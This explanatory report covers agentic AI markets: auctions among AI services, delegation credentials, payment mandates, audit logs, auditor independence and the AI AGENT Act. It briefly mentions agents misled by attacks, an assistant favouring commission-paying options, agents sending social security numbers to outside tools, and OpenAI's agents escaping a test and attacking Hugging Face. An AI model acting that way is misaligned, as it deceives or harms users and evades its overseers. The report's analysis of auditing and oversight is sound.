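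A marketplace becomes an auction when it has a deadline and a fixed rule for choosing the winner. *Price of Anarchy of First-Price Auctions in Agentic Markets* (Trivedi, Eisenstein and colleagues, 2026) studies an auction where AI services bid to answer a user's request. The highest bidder pays its bid to the platform, answers the request, and collects a reward that depends on the quality of the answer. To each service, a request is worth the expected reward minus the computing cost. The researchers, from Google DeepMind and Google Research, note that the platform, unlike a router, does not have to measure what every model is good at.

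This is a first-price auction, because the winner pays its own bid. A service that bids the full value of the request gains nothing by winning, so it bids less and risks being outbid. Suppose the request is worth 10 to a careful translation service and 8 to a weaker one. The careful service bids 5 and the weaker one bids 6. The weaker service wins, pays 6 and keeps 2. The answer produces a value of 8 instead of 10, a loss of 20%. The careful service could have won with a bid of 7 and kept 3, but it couldn't see the rival's bid.

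Economists measure such losses at equilibrium, where no service could do better on average by changing its bid. The price of anarchy is the value produced in the worst equilibrium divided by the highest possible value. Earlier work had shown that in a first-price auction this ratio is always at least 1 − 1/e (e ≈ 2.718), or about 63%, and at least 1 − 1/e², or about 86.5%, if the services' values are statistically independent.

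Trivedi and colleagues prove that close competition improves this guarantee. Suppose a second service always values the request at a share α or more of the average best value. The auction then keeps at least

(1 − 1/e) + α/e

of the highest possible value. At an α of 0.8, as in the example, this is about 93%. A loss of 20% can therefore happen on one request, but not on average. The guarantee weakens quickly if the competition is unreliable. When only two services reach 90% of the average best value, and they do so on 90% of requests, it falls back to about 63%. With four such services it is 74%, and with sixteen it is 84%.

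### Simulated bidding by 110 models

Losses were much smaller in the researchers' simulation, which used the recorded answers of 110 models to more than 30,000 questions. The auction kept 99.2% of the highest possible value in a typical equilibrium and 98.8% in one made deliberately bad. Sending each topic to its best model kept 89.4%, and using the best single model for everything kept 78.1%. Among four hand-picked markets, the largest loss was 5.1%, in the one with a good general model and three weak or specialised ones.

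These results depend on services predicting their own success accurately. The researchers estimated each model's chance of success from its record on similar questions and gave the simulated bidder that estimate. Real models predict their own success less accurately, as the evidence below shows.

An auction can also create value for the market without benefiting users. Trivedi and colleagues assume that users pay exactly what an answer is worth to them, so in their model users gain nothing, and the services and the platform share all the value. An auction could keep 99% of the value while the platform raised its prices.

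The analysis also omits income from third parties, such as payment for an ad in the answer. If the weaker service in the example earned an outside commission of 3 on every contract, winning would be worth 11 to it. It could then outbid the careful service even if both bid their full value.

Trivedi and colleagues suggest that a platform could strengthen competition by entering its own model. If the platform announces that model's value and bids exactly that amount, the guarantee follows the same formula, with α as the ratio of the model's average value to the average best value. An in-house model half as valuable as the best would raise the guarantee from 63% to 82%. They assume that the platform enters its model honestly. But a platform that bids in its own auction sees every rival's bid and has an obvious reason to let its own model win.

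### When providers predict their own performance

In a reverse auction, sellers compete for a buyer's job. *Error-Aware Reverse Auction Mechanism for Large Language Model Routing* (Chen, Xin and colleagues, 2026) proposes one in which the buyer is the platform that routes the request and the sellers are providers. Each provider states its cost and the probability that the platform will accept its answer. The platform scores each provider by multiplying the value of the task by the stated probability and subtracting the cost. The provider with the highest positive score gets the job.

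An automatic evaluator then accepts or rejects the answer. If it accepts, the buyer pays the winner the value of the task minus the runner-up's score. If it rejects, the winner pays the buyer the runner-up's score.

Suppose a translation is worth $10. A careful provider has a 90% chance of acceptance and Clausewright 70%, and both have costs of $1. If they bid honestly, their scores are 8 and 6. The careful provider wins and receives $4 if the evaluator accepts the translation, but owes $6 if it doesn't. Its average profit after costs is $2. If Clausewright claimed a 95% chance, its score of 8.5 would win the job. But it would receive $2 for an accepted translation and owe $8 for a rejected one, an average loss of $2 after costs, whereas exaggerating on an Agent Card carries no penalty.

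This removes the reason to lie, but a provider can still be wrong. In *MarketBench*, Fradkin and Krishnan (2026) asked six models to predict whether they would solve each of 93 programming tasks. Gemini 3 Pro Preview and GPT-5.2 both solved 80.6%, but Gemini had predicted 92.9% on average and GPT-5.2 only 63.2%.

The researchers converted these predictions into bids in simulated auctions, in which a model won if its bid was below a random limit between $0 and $1. A failure cost the model $2. Leaving out computing costs, Gemini's average prediction implies a bid of about 15 cents and GPT-5.2's a bid of $1.16, above the highest possible limit. Both models had the same true success rate, which implies a bid of 48 cents. Gemini won 84.6% of its auctions and GPT-5.2 won 5.4%.

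Giving the models a summary of their past results made the predictions more accurate but barely improved the auctions. In a trial with 50 tasks, a central router that picked a model for each task solved 27, and a market based on the models' bids solved 23. An earlier run of the same market had solved 29, so the results are too noisy to show which is better.

In their tests, Chen and colleagues avoid this weakness by having a small separate program, rather than the models themselves, predict each model's success from the question. Their auction scored higher than five centralised routers on all six sets of questions, though sometimes by a tiny margin, such as 0.785 against 0.783 on the general-knowledge test MMLU. The 11 models were old ones such as GPT-4 and Claude 2, and no real company was bidding for money.

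Providers in this auction also aim for the evaluator's approval, not the user's satisfaction. If the evaluator rewards fluent English but can't recognise a mistranslated indemnity clause, a provider that writes fluently wins because it has a higher chance of acceptance. Chen and colleagues prove a limit on the loss caused by evaluator errors, but that limit grows with the size of the errors.

### Credible auctions

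The discussion so far has assumed that the auctioneer follows the rules. In *Credible Auctions*, Akbarpour and Li (2020) ask when it has a reason to. They consider an auctioneer that communicates with each bidder privately and can break the rules as long as no single bidder notices. An auction is credible if the auctioneer gains nothing by cheating in this way.

In a sealed second-price auction, the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. Bidders can safely bid their full value, so the careful service bids 10, the weaker one bids 8, and the careful service wins and pays 8. This avoids the 20% loss from the first-price example. But the auctioneer can invent a rival bid of 9.90 and charge the winner that amount. This is hard to detect because the winner can't see the other bids and the loser doesn't learn what the winner paid.

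In a first-price auction, the winner knows what it bid and would notice if it were charged a different amount. Akbarpour and Li prove that, under standard assumptions, of the auctions with a single round of sealed bids that maximize the seller's revenue, only the first-price auction is credible. With one sealed round, an auctioneer can therefore offer the services either a price they can check or a reason to bid honestly, but not both.

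Chen and colleagues' reverse auction gives providers a reason to bid honestly, but, as in a second-price auction, the buyer can gain by misreporting the runner-up's score. The careful provider's payment depends on that score, which is 6, but the provider never sees it. A buyer who reported it as 7.90 would pay $2.10 for an accepted translation instead of $4. The provider would still make an average profit of 10 cents, so it would probably keep bidding.

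An ascending auction, in which the price rises until one bidder is left, can both be credible and reward honest bidding. An auctioneer that keeps an invented rival in the bidding risks losing the real bidder. But an ascending auction takes several rounds. Acquisition Talk's *An auction trilemma?* (2019) points out that some online advertising auctions have only milliseconds, which is too short for this format. A request to translate a contract could wait a few seconds, which is enough time for software to bid many times.

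According to *Dynamic Threats to Credible Auctions*, even a first-price auction is not fully credible when the seller has private information about its own costs. A platform with an in-house model has such information, so after seeing the bids it could claim that its own model would have been worth more to it and demand a higher price. Trivedi and colleagues propose announcing the in-house model's value publicly, which would help if the platform did so before receiving the bids.

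### What bidders and users still can't see

Credibility in this sense protects the bidders, not the user. The winning service can check that it paid its own bid, but a user who sends in a contract for translation gets the translation and a bill, and sees none of the bids.

The auctioneer in Akbarpour and Li's model wants to raise as much money as possible, so it has no reason to turn down the highest bid. But an operator that owns one of the services, or gets a commission from it, may prefer a lower bid from that service, and the highest bidder would only hear that someone else had won. If the operator published all bids afterwards, each service could check that its own was among them and that the highest had won, but a bid from a company that the operator secretly controls would still look genuine.

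The quality score is harder to check than the price. In the reverse auction, the buyer would pay the careful provider $4 for an accepted translation and collect $6 for a rejected one. Each false rejection is therefore worth $10 to the buyer, who has already received the translation. Chen and colleagues assume that the buyer publicly fixes the evaluator before the bidding and can't change it. This protects the provider only if it can run the same evaluator on its own answer and get the same result. Trivedi and colleagues mention the alternative of holding the reward in escrow until the answer passes agreed tests or a third party approves it. Software can come with such tests, but a translation would need the third party.

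The operator also decides which services may bid. Trivedi and colleagues recommend removing weak services before the auction, which makes the remaining competition closer but risks removing the best service by mistake. An operator could use the same filter to exclude its own service's strongest rival. The excluded service wouldn't receive the request, so it couldn't know it had grounds to complain.

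Inviting every service would remove this discretion, but it would also send them all the contract. Chen and colleagues count this as extra network traffic, which is small. For a confidential contract, the loss of privacy is a bigger problem, because in an auction among 11 providers, 10 companies would receive the text without translating it. The operator could send the services only the language, length and subject until one wins, but they would have to predict how well they would translate a contract they hadn't read.

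## Delegation records and independent audits

When a purchase passes through several agents and goes wrong, the user needs records that show who made the mistake. Suppose a user asks an assistant to book a direct flight for at most $200. The assistant passes the task to a booking agent run by a travel agency, and the user gets a $240 ticket with a stop. The user wants a refund, but the assistant's operator, the agency and the airline blame one another.

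| What may have happened | Who is at fault | Record that would show it |
|---|---|---|
| The user typed "around $200, ideally direct" | The user | The original request |
| The user approved the $240 ticket in a hurry | The user | The approval and what the screen displayed |
| The assistant left out a condition when it passed on the task | The operator | The assistant's message to the booking agent |
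| The booking agent ignored a condition | The agency | That message and the agency's order |
| The airline issued a different ticket from the one ordered | The airline | The order and the ticket |

In *An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions*, Kühlewind and Birkholz (2026) describe a similar dispute, in which a user asks for a cheap flight and gets a business-class ticket that can't be cancelled. They point out that ordinary logs typically record a payment but not the request or approval behind it. A card statement would show only that the ticket cost $240.

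The records also have to be hard to fake. The operator stores the conversation, so it could change "at most $200" to "around $200" before showing it to anyone. Even an authentic request may not settle whether a stop was allowed. In airline jargon, a "direct" flight can include a stop as long as the flight number stays the same, but the user wanted a "non-stop" flight.

### Delegation credentials

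*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) proposes that users issue their agents delegation credentials, which are signed statements that identify the user and the agent and list what the agent may do. A service can use the credential to verify that it is dealing with an AI agent, that the agent acts for a specific person, and that this person has allowed the action.

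The proposal extends OAuth 2.0 and OpenID Connect, the standards by which people log in to one service with an account from another, or let an app read their calendar. In ordinary OAuth, the user logs in and consents, and a server that manages the account issues a token to the app. A booking service that received such a credential from the assistant would check four things:

1. The signature is valid and comes from an issuer the service trusts.
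2. The credential names the agent that is presenting it and hasn't expired.
3. The order is within the credential's limits.
4. Nobody has revoked the credential.

The issuer revokes a credential when the user withdraws permission. A service that checks only the signature would still accept it, so the service also has to query the issuer or check a list of revoked credentials. Short expiry times limit the damage if it does neither.

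South and colleagues give the example of an agent buying a flight. A user could paste a card number into the conversation and tell the agent to keep to a budget, but the agent might make a mistake or be misled by an attack. The researchers would instead have the booking service store the card and enforce the spending limit. In the disputed case, a service that did this would have refused to charge $240.

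The condition about stops is harder to enforce because someone has to translate it into a rule that the booking service can apply. South and colleagues propose a method for turning permissions written in everyday language into access rules that others can audit. If the method translated "direct" in the airline's sense, which allows stops, the service could accept a flight with a stop even though it enforced the rule correctly.

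The booking agent causes a further problem, because the user's credential names only the assistant. Reece (2026) argues in *Cross-Organizational Delegation for Workload and Agent Identity* that existing mechanisms suit a single organisation and a few handovers, but can't adequately verify authority that agents pass on repeatedly. *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026), written by employees of companies including AWS, OpenAI and Okta, favours applying or extending existing standards over defining new protocols. Extending them would probably be quicker, since many services already use OAuth, but the extensions would have to verify authority across repeated handovers.

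### Signed payment mandates

The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), an extension of A2A, applies a similar idea to purchases. According to PPC Land's *FIDO Alliance forms working groups to lock down AI agent payments* (2026), Google donated AP2 to the FIDO Alliance, an industry association for authentication standards, in April 2026. Members from Mastercard and Visa chair the alliance's payments group.

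The current version, 0.2, uses signed authorisations called mandates. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol* describes how an assistant can buy something while the user is away:

1. The assistant drafts two open mandates. The checkout mandate limits what it may buy, and the payment mandate limits how much it may pay and to whom.
2. A "trusted surface", a screen that runs ordinary code instead of a language model, shows the user these limits. The user agrees, for example with a fingerprint, and the trusted surface signs the mandates.
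3. The assistant finds a ticket, and the merchant signs an offer for it.
4. The assistant creates closed mandates for exactly this offer and signs them with its own key.
5. The company that supplies the payment details, such as a digital wallet, checks the price against the user's limits. The merchant checks the items.
6. The merchant and its payment processor return signed receipts.

The checks must also run in ordinary code, so that nobody can manipulate a language model into accepting a price above the limit. If the user is present, they approve the closed mandates directly.

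AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* includes a sample payment mandate with a maximum of 20,000 cents, which happens to be the $200 in the dispute. With this mandate, the wallet should refuse to pay $240. If the payment went through anyway, the mandates would narrow down the cause:

| What the mandates show | What probably happened |
|---|---|
| An open mandate for $200 and a closed one for $240 | The wallet didn't enforce the limit |
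| An open mandate for $250 | The assistant drafted the wrong limit, and the user didn't notice |
| An open mandate without a limit | The assistant left out the limit, and the user didn't notice |
| A closed mandate for $240 that the user approved directly | The user accepted this ticket |

Mandates provide less evidence about whether the user accepted a stop. AP2 defines only two limits on what an assistant may buy: a list of merchants and a list of acceptable items. The assistant could list every direct flight on sale when the user signs, but this would exclude any flight that appeared later. Developers can define new limits, such as "no stops", if they also specify how to evaluate them. A merchant that can't tell whether an order meets a limit can ask the user to come back and confirm. But if the mandate doesn't rule out stops, a ticket with a stop complies with it, and the user has to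 rely on the operator's record of the conversation.

The current version of AP2 also doesn't cover delegation between shopping agents. An open mandate works only with the assistant's key, so the booking agent couldn't use it. If the agency sold the ticket as the merchant, the closed mandates would show that it charged $240, but not what it paid the airline.

The operator can also remain hard to check, because it may supply the trusted surface and, in one version of AP2's trust model, sign mandates with its own key instead of the user's. A mandate signed this way proves only that the operator claimed the user had agreed. The assistant, the merchant and the payment companies can present mandates as evidence, but AP2 sets no rules on how long they must keep them and gives the user no automatic way to obtain them. Under the Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP), a standard for shopping through AI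 agents, mandates apply only if both the business and the platform support them, according to UCP's *AP2 Mandates*.

### Linking records across companies

Kühlewind and Birkholz want to link the user's intent, the delegation between agents, the authorisation and the final action. Each party records its own part, and all records of one request carry the same trace identifier. Each record also identifies the event that led to it, so an auditor can put the records in order and notice some of the gaps. The table shows their four record types for the disputed ticket, with invented contents.

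| Record | Who creates it | Content |
|---|---|---|
| Interaction | The user's app | "Direct flight, at most $200" |
| Delegation | The assistant | The booking agent may spend $200, direct flights preferred |
| Authorisation transition | Whoever changes a permission | None after the first approval |
| Action | The booking agent, with a matching record from the airline | Ticket with one stop, $240 |

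These records would settle the dispute. The operator would be accountable for the stop because the assistant turned a condition into a preference, and the agency would be accountable for the extra $40 because the booking agent exceeded a limit it had received. The missing authorisation transition suggests that the user never agreed to a higher price.

Kühlewind and Birkholz call for an independent service rather than relying on the agents to keep honest records of themselves. The service signs the records and enters them in a transparency log, a register that anyone with permission can add to but nobody can remove entries from. If the app registered the user's request before the booking, the operator couldn't change "at most" to "around" after the user complained. The log can't show that the first version was accurate, so the record can include an attestation of the software that produced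 it.

They also allow agents to run their own record stores and exchange copies over their existing connection. This is cheaper, but it requires more trust in the companies that run the agents. Still, if the assistant and the airline both keep good records, the agency can't hide much by keeping none, because the auditor can use their records to compare what the agency was asked to do with what it ordered.

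The architecture can't help if all the parties collude or a service refuses to record what happened. It also works only after the fact, whereas a service that checks a delegation credential or mandate can stop a purchase.

The proposal is far from a standard. The first version, *An Architecture for Auditing AI Agent Delegation and Interactions*, appeared in May 2026, and the current one dates from 7 September. It is an individual draft that expires in March 2027 unless someone renews it, and its record formats are only illustrations. Kühlewind requested an IETF session on the work, titled *Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)* (2026), but the IETF declined the request on 6 July for reasons not included in the public history.

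### A ticket that breaks no rule

Suppose the assistant had bought a direct flight for $195. The user later found that a similar direct flight cost $160, and that only the more expensive one paid the operator an $8 commission. Every credential, mandate and delegation record would still be in order, because the user had authorised any direct flight up to $200.

Nishant Kaushik, the FIDO Alliance's chief technology officer, lists the questions that disputes about agent payments raise: what the user authorised, what the agent was allowed to do, and whether the transaction stayed within those bounds. None of them asks why the agent chose this seller. To answer that, an operator would have to log more:

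| What to log | What it could reveal | Personal data | Trade secrets |
|---|---|---|---|
| The options, including those a filter removed | A better flight that the assistant passed over | Some | Suppliers and ranking |
| Payments and ownership ties for each option | A reason to prefer one flight | None | Commission contracts |
| The operator's instructions at the time | An order to favour a partner | None | The system prompt |
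| The questions to the user and the answers | A question that steered the user | A lot | Few |

The delegation record's list of options has to include those the user doesn't see. Uberti-Bona Marin, Bertaglia and colleagues audited chatbots' product advice in *If I Had to Buy Just ONE* (2026). Through OpenAI's developer interface, web searches returned an average of 37 pages per question, and the answers cited about 3. The researchers couldn't tell how the other pages had influenced the advice.

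A log of one booking would rarely prove bias, because the assistant may have passed over a cheaper $160 flight for a good reason, such as a 5 a.m. departure. With 1,000 logged bookings, an auditor could rerun the same requests without the information about commissions and the instructions to favour partners. If the assistant chose the flight with a commission 600 times in the original bookings and 450 times in the rerun, the payments probably influenced its choices. The test requires the same model, which its developer may have withdrawn by then. It also wouldn't detect a filter that removed cheaper flights before the assistant saw them, unless the log included those flights.

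### What such a log would cost

Logs of requests can reveal an illness, a job search or a planned divorce. Kühlewind and Birkholz therefore suggest registering only a hash of a conversation and keeping the text elsewhere. The operator could then delete the text once the period for complaints has passed. A short record, such as one giving a commission rate, needs a random number added before it is hashed. Otherwise, anyone with the hash could try every plausible rate until one matched.

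Records can reveal information about a user even when they contain no text. Services can use a shared identifier to link a user's activities, and the airline can see from the list of earlier participants which assistant and agency the user employed. Kühlewind and Birkholz propose encrypting these identifiers so that only certain auditors can read them, or using a different identifier for each service when nobody needs to link the user's activities. AP2 has a similar protection for prices. The payment mandate goes to the payment companies, so an airline that doesn't process its own payments needn't learn that the user would have paid $200.

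The operator's instructions and payments contain no personal data, and the operator needs to store only one copy of each version of its system prompt. The objection to logging them is commercial, because a competitor could copy a good prompt and a published commission rate could weaken the operator in its next negotiation. These risks justify showing the records to an auditor in confidence, but they hardly justify not keeping them. Payments should be logged first, because they reveal a motive directly without reducing the user's privacy. Operators that earn commissions have little reason to keep such records voluntarily, and the Senate bill covered in the next section includes record-keeping duties.

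### Grading an auditor's independence

An auditor who depends on the operator may overlook what the records show. In *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026) argue that independence is a matter of degree and grade it from 0 to 3 in three respects, including who controls the auditor and who could have altered the evidence.

| Grade | Who controls the auditor | What the evidence withstands |
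|---|---|---|
| 0 | The company reviews itself | Nothing, since it is the agent's own account |
| 1 | Another team in the same reporting line | Changes by the agent, but not by its provider |
| 2 | A separate organisation that the company pays | Changes after an outside witness has confirmed the record |
| 3 | Someone else appoints and pays the auditor, who has enforceable access rights | Fabrication before that point, for example because secure hardware produced the record |

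The remaining grade measures how much technology the auditor's own AI shares with the system under audit. An auditing agent that uses the same model gets a 0, and a person who repeats an important check gets a 3 for that check. Shared technology matters because two copies of a model tend to miss the same faults. If the assistant and the auditor each miss a fault with probability p, and their misses have a correlation of ρ, both miss it with probability

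p² + ρ·p(1 − p)

With p at 20%, the chance that both miss a fault is 4% if their misses are unrelated, 12% at a correlation of 0.5, and 20% if they always miss the same faults, in which case the auditor adds nothing. Adding more auditors of the same kind doesn't help much. At a correlation of 0.5, ten of them are equivalent to about 1.8 independent auditors, and no number of them is equivalent to more than two.

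An audit's overall grade is the lowest of its grades for control, shared technology and evidence. Suppose the operator pays an accounting firm to find out whether commissions influence its bookings. The firm uses an AI agent that runs on the same model as the assistant and reads the operator's own logs. The audit gets a 2 for control, a 0 for shared technology and a 1 for evidence, so its overall grade is 0. If people repeated the important checks, the overall grade would rise to 1. If the operator also sent its records to an outside log as it made them, the grade would rise to 2. To reach a 3, someone other than the operator would have to appoint and pay the firm, and the evidence would have to come from secure hardware.

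The lowest grade alone leaves out a lot, so readers need all three grades. Sharing a model matters less in this audit than in most, because ordinary software can compare payments with bookings.

Ghanem and Al-Bander calculate that a conventional internal audit, with a human team, a second AI agent and the provider's logs, would find only 5.9% of the faults it could in principle detect. This estimate assumes that 90% of the misses by an auditor from the same model family have a common cause, and that the internal team has a 60% chance of reporting a fault.

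Ghanem and Al-Bander also warn that an authentic record can be incomplete. They cite a register of 3,413 web addresses from which researchers had to exclude 82 because the software might have read only part of the page. A signature on the part it did read would still be valid. Likewise, secure hardware could confirm a list of three flights even if the operator had filtered out forty others. They therefore want each important record to show whether the observation was complete, what it was drawn from and what was left out. They acknowledge that their grades don't indicate whether an audit covered the right questions.

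### Checking agents against privacy policies

Users can carry out some audits themselves. In *AUDAGENT*, Zheng, Chen and Hu (2025) built a tool that checks whether an agent handles data as its privacy policy allows. Several language models first read the policy and vote on what it permits for each type of data, including who may receive the data and how long the company may keep it. While the agent works, a program on the user's computer looks for sensitive data in what the agent receives and sends. The tool shows the user any apparent violation.

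In the AudAgent tests, many agents didn't refuse to process highly sensitive data, such as US social security numbers, through outside tools. These included some agents that ran on Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek. Many privacy policies also lacked explicit safeguards for such data. Checking compliance therefore isn't enough, because an agent can follow its policy and still send a social security number to another company. AudAgent blocks these transfers even if the policy permits them.

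Zheng and colleagues assume that the software controlling the agent runs on the user's device. Users can't install a tool like AudAgent on the operator's servers, where many assistants run. Even on the user's device, AudAgent monitors only what the agent exchanges with others. It could show that a contract went to a translation service, but not whether the service passed it to a subcontractor or deleted it on time. It also can't detect commissions, which go from one company to another without passing through the user's computer.

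### Product advice on the website and through the developer interface

Outside auditors often test models through an API because it gives them more control than a website. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues examined whether API results match what consumers see. They asked 117 real shopping questions three times each through five channels: the ChatGPT and Gemini websites, each company's API, and Google's AI Overviews. This produced 1,536 answers. They compared the source websites of two answers using the same overlap measure as the census of ads in tool results.

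| Average overlap between sources | ChatGPT | Gemini |
|---|---|---|
| Website and API, same question | 12.0% | 14.8% |
| Website, same question repeated | 26.0% | 29.8% |
| API, same question repeated | 37.9% | 43.0% |

The ChatGPT API is therefore a poor substitute for the ChatGPT website, although part of the mismatch is ordinary variation, since even the website seldom repeats its own sources. Manufacturers' sites such as Nvidia's also appeared more often through the API, and technology magazines more often on the website. An auditor who used only the API could overestimate how often consumers see manufacturers' claims about their own products.

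It is unclear why the results differ. The researchers may have compared two different models: they used GPT-5.6 Luna in the API, but the ChatGPT website didn't show which model had answered. When asked, ChatGPT named GPT-5.6 Luna, but the tests of model identity showed that such answers are weak evidence. The researchers also compared only the sources between the API and the consumer versions, and analysed the recommended products only in the consumer versions.

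Those products often changed from one attempt to the next. Two ChatGPT answers to the same question had an average product overlap of only 18%, compared with 29% for Gemini and 42% for AI Overviews. The true figures are somewhat higher, because the count treated "iPhone 14" and "Apple iPhone 14" as different products. A single ChatGPT recommendation of an advertiser's phone is weak evidence of bias, because ChatGPT might recommend another phone an hour later.

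ChatGPT nevertheless sounded the most certain. It used phrases of personal preference, such as "my pick", in 79% of the answers that recommended a product, compared with 7% for Gemini and 2% for AI Overviews. A user who asks only once can't tell how unstable the pick is.

Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues didn't test whether payments influence the advice, but their results suggest caution in applying the experiments on sponsored flights to consumer apps, because those experiments used system prompts the researchers wrote and didn't test the apps. The audit of product advice also has a weakness by Ghanem and Al-Bander's standards, because it used GPT-5.6 Luna to classify the answers, including ChatGPT's, though the researchers first checked its classifications against human ones.

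EU rules may soon give auditors better access to internal records. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues note that the European Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine at the end of August 2026. This brought it under the stricter part of the Digital Services Act, which requires independent audits and gives researchers access to data. The company pays for these audits, so they would score at most 2 for who controls the auditor. Auditors could still learn much more about payments and instructions from internal records than from putting thousands of questions to the website.

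## The AI AGENT Act and the duty of loyalty

S. 5051, the Senate bill with record-keeping duties, would make AI agents owe their users a duty of loyalty. In return, it would give those agents access to large online platforms, which can now try to shut them out. Amazon has gone to court to block Perplexity, an AI company whose Comet browser includes an assistant that can log in to a user's Amazon account and place orders.

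### Amazon v. Perplexity

According to Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026), Amazon told Perplexity before Comet's release that it would not authorise Perplexity's AI products to use its store. Perplexity declined to give the assistant a user-agent string, a line of text that would have let Amazon identify and block it. Amazon sued in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), a federal law against unauthorised access to computers, and a similar California law.

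Amazon accuses Perplexity of covertly entering customers' private accounts, creating security risks and ignoring repeated requests to stop. The Indian Express' *Amazon loses US court ban on Perplexity’s AI shopping tools* also reports Perplexity's reply that Amazon objects because AI agents "don't have eyeballs" for its advertising, and that internet users have a right to choose their own AI. A shop has good reason to want to know whether a customer or a program is logging in. But Amazon also earns money from the ads that Comet's users skip, so it could lose revenue even if an assistant identified itself and never made a mistake.

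On 9 March 2026, a district court in California ordered Perplexity to keep its assistant off Amazon while the case continued. The court found that Amazon would probably win because it had not authorised the access, even if its customers had, according to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026). The order never took effect because the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western US, paused it on 17 March, according to Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026).

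On 4 August the Ninth Circuit overturned the order. Its main reason, quoted in McCarthy's *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (2026), was that the assistant is "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes". The customer uses that tool to access Amazon through their own computer, so Perplexity probably doesn't "access" Amazon. The judges also worried that Amazon's reading of the law could expose ordinary users to criminal liability. The Knight First Amendment Institute and the ACLU, a civil liberties group, had urged the court to reject that reading, according to the institute's *Ninth Circuit Vacates Injunction Against Perplexity's AI Agents*.

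Amazon asked the court to reconsider, arguing that the ruling weakened website owners' ability to set terms for "potentially destructive AI agents", as MediaPost's *Amazon Presses Perplexity Shopping Agent Ban* reports. The court refused on 10 September.

### What the ruling leaves to Amazon

The ruling doesn't give users a right to use an agent on Amazon. The court decided only what "access" means under the hacking laws, on the facts before it, and left open whether Perplexity could be liable in other ways. It added in a footnote that Amazon can still regulate access through its terms of service.

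In September, Amazon also used those terms against Muse, Meta's new AI assistant, blocking it with a popup that told users an unauthorised agent had violated its Conditions of Use. Constantin (2026) reports in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* that Meta had declined to remove Amazon from Muse. Amazon says that Muse doesn't identify itself and appears to store customers' login details. Meta had said at launch that Muse can't see passwords or payment methods.

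Amazon's spokesperson compared Muse to food delivery apps, which she said should respect a restaurant's decision not to take part. The comparison is only partly convincing, because a delivery app lists other companies' menus on its own platform, whereas Muse uses the customer's existing Amazon account. A human assistant who shopped with their employer's login would be a closer match, and few shops would try to stop that person.

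If a platform relies on its terms of service, the customer may be the one who breaks them. In comments published with McCarthy's article, the law professor Eric Goldman asks where the ruling leaves Perplexity's users, since Amazon could perhaps sue them instead. He thinks websites that enforce such terms strictly could make ordinary browsing legally risky, but that server operators need some power to keep hostile software out.

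Amazon filed an amended complaint on 21 September, accusing Perplexity of telling the Ninth Circuit something that was contradicted by evidence from Perplexity's own servers. On 1 December, Eslinger (2026) reported in *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid* that the district judge had narrowed the new complaint but let the claims about the assistant on iPhones and iPads go ahead.

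The Ninth Circuit's reasoning would be weaker for an assistant that runs on its operator's servers, because the operator's computer would contact the platform. Many assistants work this way, and their operators may not be able to rely on the August ruling even if the assistants do the same job as Comet.

### The right to delegate

Senator Mark Warner of Virginia released a discussion draft of the AI AGENT Act on 29 June 2026 and asked for comments. He introduced the bill on 21 July, the same day OpenAI reported that its agents had carried out the attack on the AI company Hugging Face. Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) reports that Warner cited the attack when he presented the bill. The attack is a poor argument for the bill, though, because the bill covers agents that a user has authorised, and OpenAI's agents had escaped from a test.

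The official record, U.S. Senate's *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (2026), lists Warner as the only sponsor at introduction and shows that the Senate sent the bill to its commerce committee. The bill has the same official title, page count and references to federal statutes as the draft, so the structure probably changed little. The provisions described below are those of the June draft, and the wording of individual duties may have changed since then. If Congress doesn't pass the bill before its term ends on 3 January 2027, it lapses and a senator would have to introduce it again.

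The *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (Office of Sen. Mark Warner, 2026) would give every user of a large online platform the right to appoint a "custodial user agent", which is software that the user has expressly authorised to deal with the platform, within limits and until the user withdraws permission. The agent could manage the user's purchases, posts and account settings on the same terms as the user. The platform would have to provide an interface for the agent.

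A platform, including an AI service, counts as large if it had more than 50 million US customers or subscribers in any month of the past year. ChatGPT would probably qualify if its free users count as customers, and OpenAI would then have to let a user's outside agent operate that user's ChatGPT account. A translation service below that threshold would have no such obligation.

Under the draft, Amazon could reject an agent whose operator hadn't registered with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, or an agent that repeatedly aided fraud. It could also set security standards if it filed them with the FTC. If it rejected an agent for failing them, it would have to explain why and allow the operator 14 days to fix the problem. The operator could appeal to the FTC.

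Amazon could charge heavy users of the interface a fee, but only in proportion to the cost, complexity and risk of providing access. Lost advertising isn't obviously a cost of this kind. Amazon would learn which agents were entering its store, as it says it wants, but would lose much of its power to exclude those that skip ads.

A platform with its own shopping assistant would also have to offer competing agents an interface that works equally well. Without this rule, a platform could admit competing agents but give them slower searches or fewer functions than its own.

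### Loyalty, care and records

The draft's duties apply to every custodial user agent, including one that belongs to a large platform.

| Duty | What the draft requires | Where it may fall short |
|---|---|---|
| Loyalty | The agent may not act in a way that benefits it to the user's detriment | Money goes to the operator, and the text mentions only a benefit to the agent |
| Care | The agent acts as carefully as an ordinarily prudent person would | Courts have little experience of applying this standard to software |
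| Data | The agent uses data only for the service the user delegated, and never for advertising, profiling or sale | A user can hardly check what happens on the operator's servers |
| Records | The agent keeps real-time records of its actions and gives them to the user on request | A commission or a rejected option isn't an action |
| Passing on authority | The agent needs the user's specific permission, and the recipient takes on the same duties | It is unclear whether a call to an outside tool passes on authority |

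The agent also may not cause foreseeable harm or act against the user's directions or reasonable expectations. The user can't waive any of these duties, so a clause in the terms of service that permits hidden commissions would have no effect.

The rule about passing on authority would require the user to approve a travel agency before an assistant let the agency's agent spend $200, since that clearly passes on authority. An assistant that sends a text to a translation model may only be using a tool. If courts or the FTC decided that this also passes on authority, the user would be asked for approval at every link in a chain of routers and servers, and would probably soon approve every request without reading it.

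The records would help the user in the $240 plane ticket case by showing what the assistant ordered. The draft leaves the records' format to later standards, which could build on signed mandates or linked delegation records.

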